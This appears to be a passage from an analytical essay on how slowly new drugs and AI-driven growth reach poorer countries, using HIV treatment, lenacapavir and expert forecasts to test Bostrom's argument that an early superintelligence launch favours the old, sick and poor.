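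The sample in *Timing of launches of essential medicines across the world* (Kuha, 2025) leaves out drugs for HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and neglected tropical diseases. International donors have concentrated on several of these diseases, so drugs for them may have spread differently. The sample is also limited to medicines that experts consider important enough to list as essential, and less valued drugs may have taken longer to arrive or never arrived.

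*Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, by Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, followed 642 new drugs in up to 76 countries between 1983 and 2002 and found that 45% reached ten or fewer countries within a decade. One example is lovastatin, a cholesterol drug that went on sale in Egypt 12 years after its American approval.

When a drug arrives late, however, patients may already have a similar one. Kuha groups lovastatin with simvastatin and three similar drugs, any of which can do the same job. Half of his markets had at least one of the five within 2.2 years, although the last, Bangladesh, didn't get one until 1999. For AI, the relevant lag is the time until people get some treatment that slows ageing, which could be shorter than the lag for a particular product.

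Vaccines and malaria tools spread even more slowly. Brooks, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing new health interventions in developing countries*, checked when national health systems began using four vaccines and three malaria products. Five years after approval, no low-income country had started using any of the vaccines, and after ten years an average of 4% had adopted each one. The malaria products averaged 7% after five years and 37% after ten. The fastest to spread was a combination drug treatment for malaria, which 70% of low-income countries had adopted within ten years. The slow adoption was partly due to a lack of funding at the time. The hepatitis B vaccine, for example, was approved in 1982 but had no major international funding until 2000.

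### Which delays AI could shorten

A faster route from idea to working treatment is the part of medicine where AI's help is easiest to imagine. Mao and colleagues timed 59 health products, from malaria drugs to newborn breathing devices, through each stage until at least 20% uptake in low- and middle-income countries. Leaving out 13 Covid-19 vaccines, the median times were:

- Idea to proof that the product works: 10.6 years.
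- Proof to first approval: 2.6 years.
- Approval to first use in a country: about four months.
- First use to 20% uptake: 5.0 years.

Even if AI made the first stage instant, the other three would take about eight years. This sum is rough because medians don't add exactly and Mao and colleagues estimated some missing dates. At 20% uptake, most potential patients would still be without the product.

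Covid-19 vaccines moved through every stage far faster, so governments can shorten these times when they are alarmed enough. But a vaccine trial can show results within months during a pandemic, because infections are common, while a trial of a treatment for ageing might need years of observation.

Approval adds a separate delay, since a drug approved in one country often needs approval again in the next. AJMC's *Global Gaps in Drug Access After FDA Approval* (2025) describes a study of whether drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2015 and 2018 became available in the countries that hosted their trials. Within five years of American approval, 82% of the medicines tested in western Europe were available there, compared with 28% of those tested in Africa. AI could prepare applications and check data quickly, but regulators would still have to decide whether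 to trust the results.

Companies also launch drugs sooner where they can earn more. In data from Cockburn and colleagues, moving from no patents on drugs to long ones cut a country's launch delay by about 55%, while price controls lengthened it by at least 25%. A government that wants new drugs quickly may therefore have to accept prices that many of its citizens can't pay. HIV treatment is an example of how much harm such prices can do.

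### HIV treatment and lenacapavir

In late 1996, doctors in rich countries began using a combination of three drugs that turned HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one. The drugs cost about $10,000 a year. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* (Ford, Calmy and Mills, 2011) reports that UN agencies, academics and major donors all argued that poor countries should spend their money on prevention instead. According to *Integrating HIV Prevention and Treatment*, only one in 50 people with advanced disease in sub-Saharan Africa had the drugs at the start of 2004.

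The price of the antiretroviral combination fell first. In early 2001 an Indian manufacturer announced it could make the drugs for less than a dollar a day, and within a decade competition had brought the cost down to almost $50 a year. Large international funding followed from 2003. *Factors influencing global antiretroviral procurement prices* puts the number of people on treatment worldwide at about 300,000 in 2002 and 3 million in late 2007. Another 7 million people still lacked the treatment they needed, 11 years after the drugs had transformed care in rich countries.

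By then the staff shortage had become a major obstacle. Malawi had a hundredth as many doctors per person as the United States. Health services responded by simplifying the treatment and training nurses to give it, and trials later confirmed that nurses did this as well as doctors. The effect of treatment shows how harmful the delay had been. *HIV diagnosis and treatment status in individuals dying from HIV* estimates that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths in South Africa between 2000 and 2014.

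HIV treatment is a fair comparison for a life-extending drug because it offered people decades of life and was known to work. Cost-effectiveness arguments contributed to the delay in providing it in Africa. Analysts compared the treatment at its patented price with cheaper forms of prevention and concluded that Africa couldn't afford it. That conclusion no longer held once the price fell to $50 a year, which happened only after people challenged the original price.

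Lenacapavir, the newest HIV drug, has spread much faster. It is a twice-yearly injection that prevents almost all infections. The Global Fund's *Prevention Breakthrough* (2026) calls it the first HIV prevention product to reach rich and poorer countries in the same year, 2025. The first generic version received tentative FDA approval 16 months after the original, and allAfrica's *Generic HIV Prevention Injection Moves Closer to 120 Countries After FDA Approval* (2026) reports that it is expected to cost about as much as the daily pills it could replace. The generic arrived in Zambia in November 2026, a year after the original reached sub-Saharan Africa, according to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026).

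The Global Fund helped pay for the rollout and has an interest in calling it a success, but the dates show a much shorter delay than the seven years after 1996. Governments and donors can therefore nearly eliminate the delay before first use when they plan for it.

Getting enough of the drug to everyone who wants it is taking longer. Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) describes demand as far greater than the original maker's supply. *South Africa Grapples With The Promise And Price Of Injectable Lenacapavir* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that cost is still an obstacle there. Yet lenacapavir is easy to deliver, because it requires only two injections a year and is for people at risk of one disease. Nearly every adult would want a treatment that reversed ageing, and regrowing neurons or repairing arteries would probably need far more skilled care.

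Superintelligence might supply that care itself, with cheap factories and robots that do the work of doctors. If it could, historical lags would be a poor guide. But relying on this possibility adds an assumption to the launch rule, which already assumes that superintelligence can make old people biologically young.

### Forecasts for poorer countries

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how many people would die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023.

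A fall of 80% would be a great achievement, but it is slower than a technological optimist might expect. In the rapid scenario, AI matches the best medical researchers by 2030, and doctors can already treat all three diseases. In effect, the median expert expects that after two decades of such research, half a million people a year would still die of illnesses with known treatments.

In comments explaining their predictions, many forecasters doubted that new AI-designed treatments would be the main reason deaths fall in the near term, because they blamed current deaths on poverty and weak health systems. Several thought AI could help more by making poor countries richer.

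The difference between the two scenarios is 1.15 million deaths a year. If AI prevented that many every year for 30 years, it would save 34.5 million lives, or 0.43% of 8 billion people. A planner who counted every death equally would accept an extinction risk of at most 0.43% in exchange (own calculation). Counting life-years would raise this limit somewhat, since malaria mostly kills young children. But the large cutoffs in Bostrom's model come from slowing ageing, and preventing infectious diseases in poor countries would justify only a small fraction of that risk.

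The same panel expected rich countries to gain more from AI-driven growth. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The median forecast for emerging and developing economies was close to 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025 and almost 6% a year in the 2000s. Some panellists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from farms to factories.

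On these figures, poorer economies would still grow faster than richer ones, but they would catch up much more slowly. At 2025's growth rates, the ratio between the two groups' total output would halve in about 30 years. If poorer economies grew at 6% and richer ones at 5%, it would take about 73 years (own calculation). If poverty is the reason patients go without treatments, slower catch-up would also mean a longer wait for those treatments to reach them.

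### Growth that arrives ten years late

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, is much more pessimistic about the gap. It examines what happens if AI transforms rich economies first and poor ones ten years later.

In its model, people or machines perform each task in the economy. AI raises machines' share of tasks along an S-shaped curve, and economic growth rises with that share, reaching 18% a year at full automation. The process takes 15 years in rich countries. Poorer countries follow the same curve after a delay because their economies depend more on physical work, which AI automates later, and because they have less capital and less reliable electricity. Low wages also make automation less worthwhile. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a $65,000 worker in Seattle, but not if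 it replaces a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe.

The ten-year figure is based partly on how earlier technologies spread. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. Widespread use took longer. Smartphones, for example, took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

After 25 years, average income in the developing world outside China, home to 5.4 billion people, is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. Most of this gap comes from the growth rate and the length of the lag. If growth is 18% instead of, say, 2%, missing ten years of the extra 16 points divides income by e^(0.16 × 10), or about five. With the 5% growth that the expert panel expects, the same lag would leave incomes only about 26% lower (own calculation). Coefficient Giving says the 18% rate is for readers who already accept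 full automation, including most physical work, and concedes that the argument matters much less without that assumption.

It values each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion in income, or the equivalent of saving 115 million lives. The second figure is the income converted into lives, not a forecast of deaths from a year's delay. The conversion uses the funder's rate, which treats a life as worth about 66 years of a person's income. At the 180 years that Jones uses, the same income would equal about 42 million lives (own calculation), which is still enormous but nearly two-thirds lower.

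Coefficient Giving considers the objection that poor countries could import the results, including pills that cure every disease, and answers that they would need money to buy them. This answer is weaker for medicines than for robots. Once researchers know how to make a pill, others can copy it cheaply, and the price of HIV treatment fell by more than 99% without poor countries becoming rich. The answer would apply better to treatments that need surgeons, laboratories or regular monitoring.

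Others think a ten-year lag is too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the analysis, pointed out that many countries have never fully adopted electricity, so a fixed delay may be the wrong model. Coefficient Giving agrees that its assumption is probably too optimistic about poor countries. AI might shorten the lag by giving a factory in Nigeria, for example, the expertise it lacks, but Coefficient Giving doubts that this would outweigh the other barriers.

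If faster growth reaches poorer people late, they also have less reason to accept more risk than Americans do. In Jones's model with γ = 2, someone with a quarter of American consumption would accept a risk of up to 21% for faster growth alone, and up to 42% if AI also halves mortality. If both benefits arrive ten years late, these cutoffs fall to 15% and 36% (own calculation).

### Do the worst-off gain from an early launch?

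Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. Old and sick people have few years to lose if AI goes wrong, and they may not live long enough to see a later, safer launch. Poor people have a lower quality of life to lose and more room for improvement.

Bostrom considers the objection that populations in poor countries are younger, so their people might have more years left on average than people in rich countries, and more reason to wait. He replies that they still have fewer years left on average, because their youth only partly offsets the difference in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

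All of this assumes the treatments arrive in time. The table shows how a delay changes the cutoff, depending on how many years people have left to live. It uses a 3% discount rate and 1,400 years of life after treatment (own calculation).

| Years left without AI | No lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag | 30-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 47% | 19% | 6% |
| 40 | 44% | 31% | 21% | 13% |
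| 60 | 34% | 25% | 17% | 11% |

With no lag, the person with ten years left should accept far more risk than anyone else. With a 20-year lag, the three cutoffs are almost the same, and with a 30-year lag, the oldest person should be the most cautious. People who die before the treatment arrives have taken the risk of extinction without benefiting from the treatment. If people have ten years left on average and the lag is 20 years, 86% of them would die before it arrived. The true share would be higher for the very old, because their risk of death rises every year and the model holds it constant.

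Bostrom's conclusion about timing is more robust than these cutoffs suggest. Even if treatments arrive 20 years after launch, an earlier launch still brings them closer, and old people have the least time left. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for a person with ten years left is 1.6 years with no lag, 6.3 years with a ten-year lag and 14.6 years with a 20-year lag. For a person with 40 years left, the best wait with a 20-year lag is 18.5 years. The older person still prefers an earlier launch, but by about four years instead of almost ten. With a 30-year lag, the older person prefers a later launch than the younger one does (own calculation).

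Poverty is a harder case for Bostrom because it is linked to how long people wait for treatment. If someone in a poor country with 35 years left and someone in a rich country with 40 both got the treatment at launch, the poorer person's cutoff would be higher, at 48% against 44%. A lag of just over two years for the poorer person alone would cancel the difference. With the median waits that Wouters and Kuha measured, the poorer person's cutoff is 36% and the richer person's is 41%, and the poorer person should prefer a launch about eight months later (own calculation).

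That reversal is small, and it leaves out the larger improvement in living standards that a poor person might enjoy, though this improvement would probably arrive late as well. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but treats this as outside the scope of his paper. Any argument for speed that appeals to the interests of the poor should account for this unequal benefit.

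Within rich countries, too, medical advances reach some people later than others. Congdon (2026), in *The Ethics of Extending Life*, reports that clinics offering longevity medicine, which uses genetic tests and close monitoring to prevent age-related disease, often charge patients directly, so wealthy people have been the first to use it. Jordan Weiss, a researcher on ageing whom Congdon interviewed, argues that making every test free would not be enough, because people also need someone to explain the results. American men in the top 1% of earners already live 14.6 years longer than those in the bottom 1%. Many of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists expected American life expectancy to rise unevenly across income groups, though the optimists thought AI would lead to treatments for the leading causes of death that most Americans could use.

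The people with the strongest claim under Bostrom's argument are old, sick and poor, and past patterns suggest that they would often benefit last. Someone who wants to help them has a reason to shorten the lag before advances reach patients, as well as to choose the launch date. If everyone has 40 years left and discounts at 3%, cutting the lag from 20 years to ten would add 3.5 discounted years per person to the value of a successful launch (own calculation), without adding any risk of extinction. Some of the work of shortening the lag, such as training health workers and agreeing on shared drug approvals, could begin before a launch, during the delay that is often optimal in Bostrom's model.
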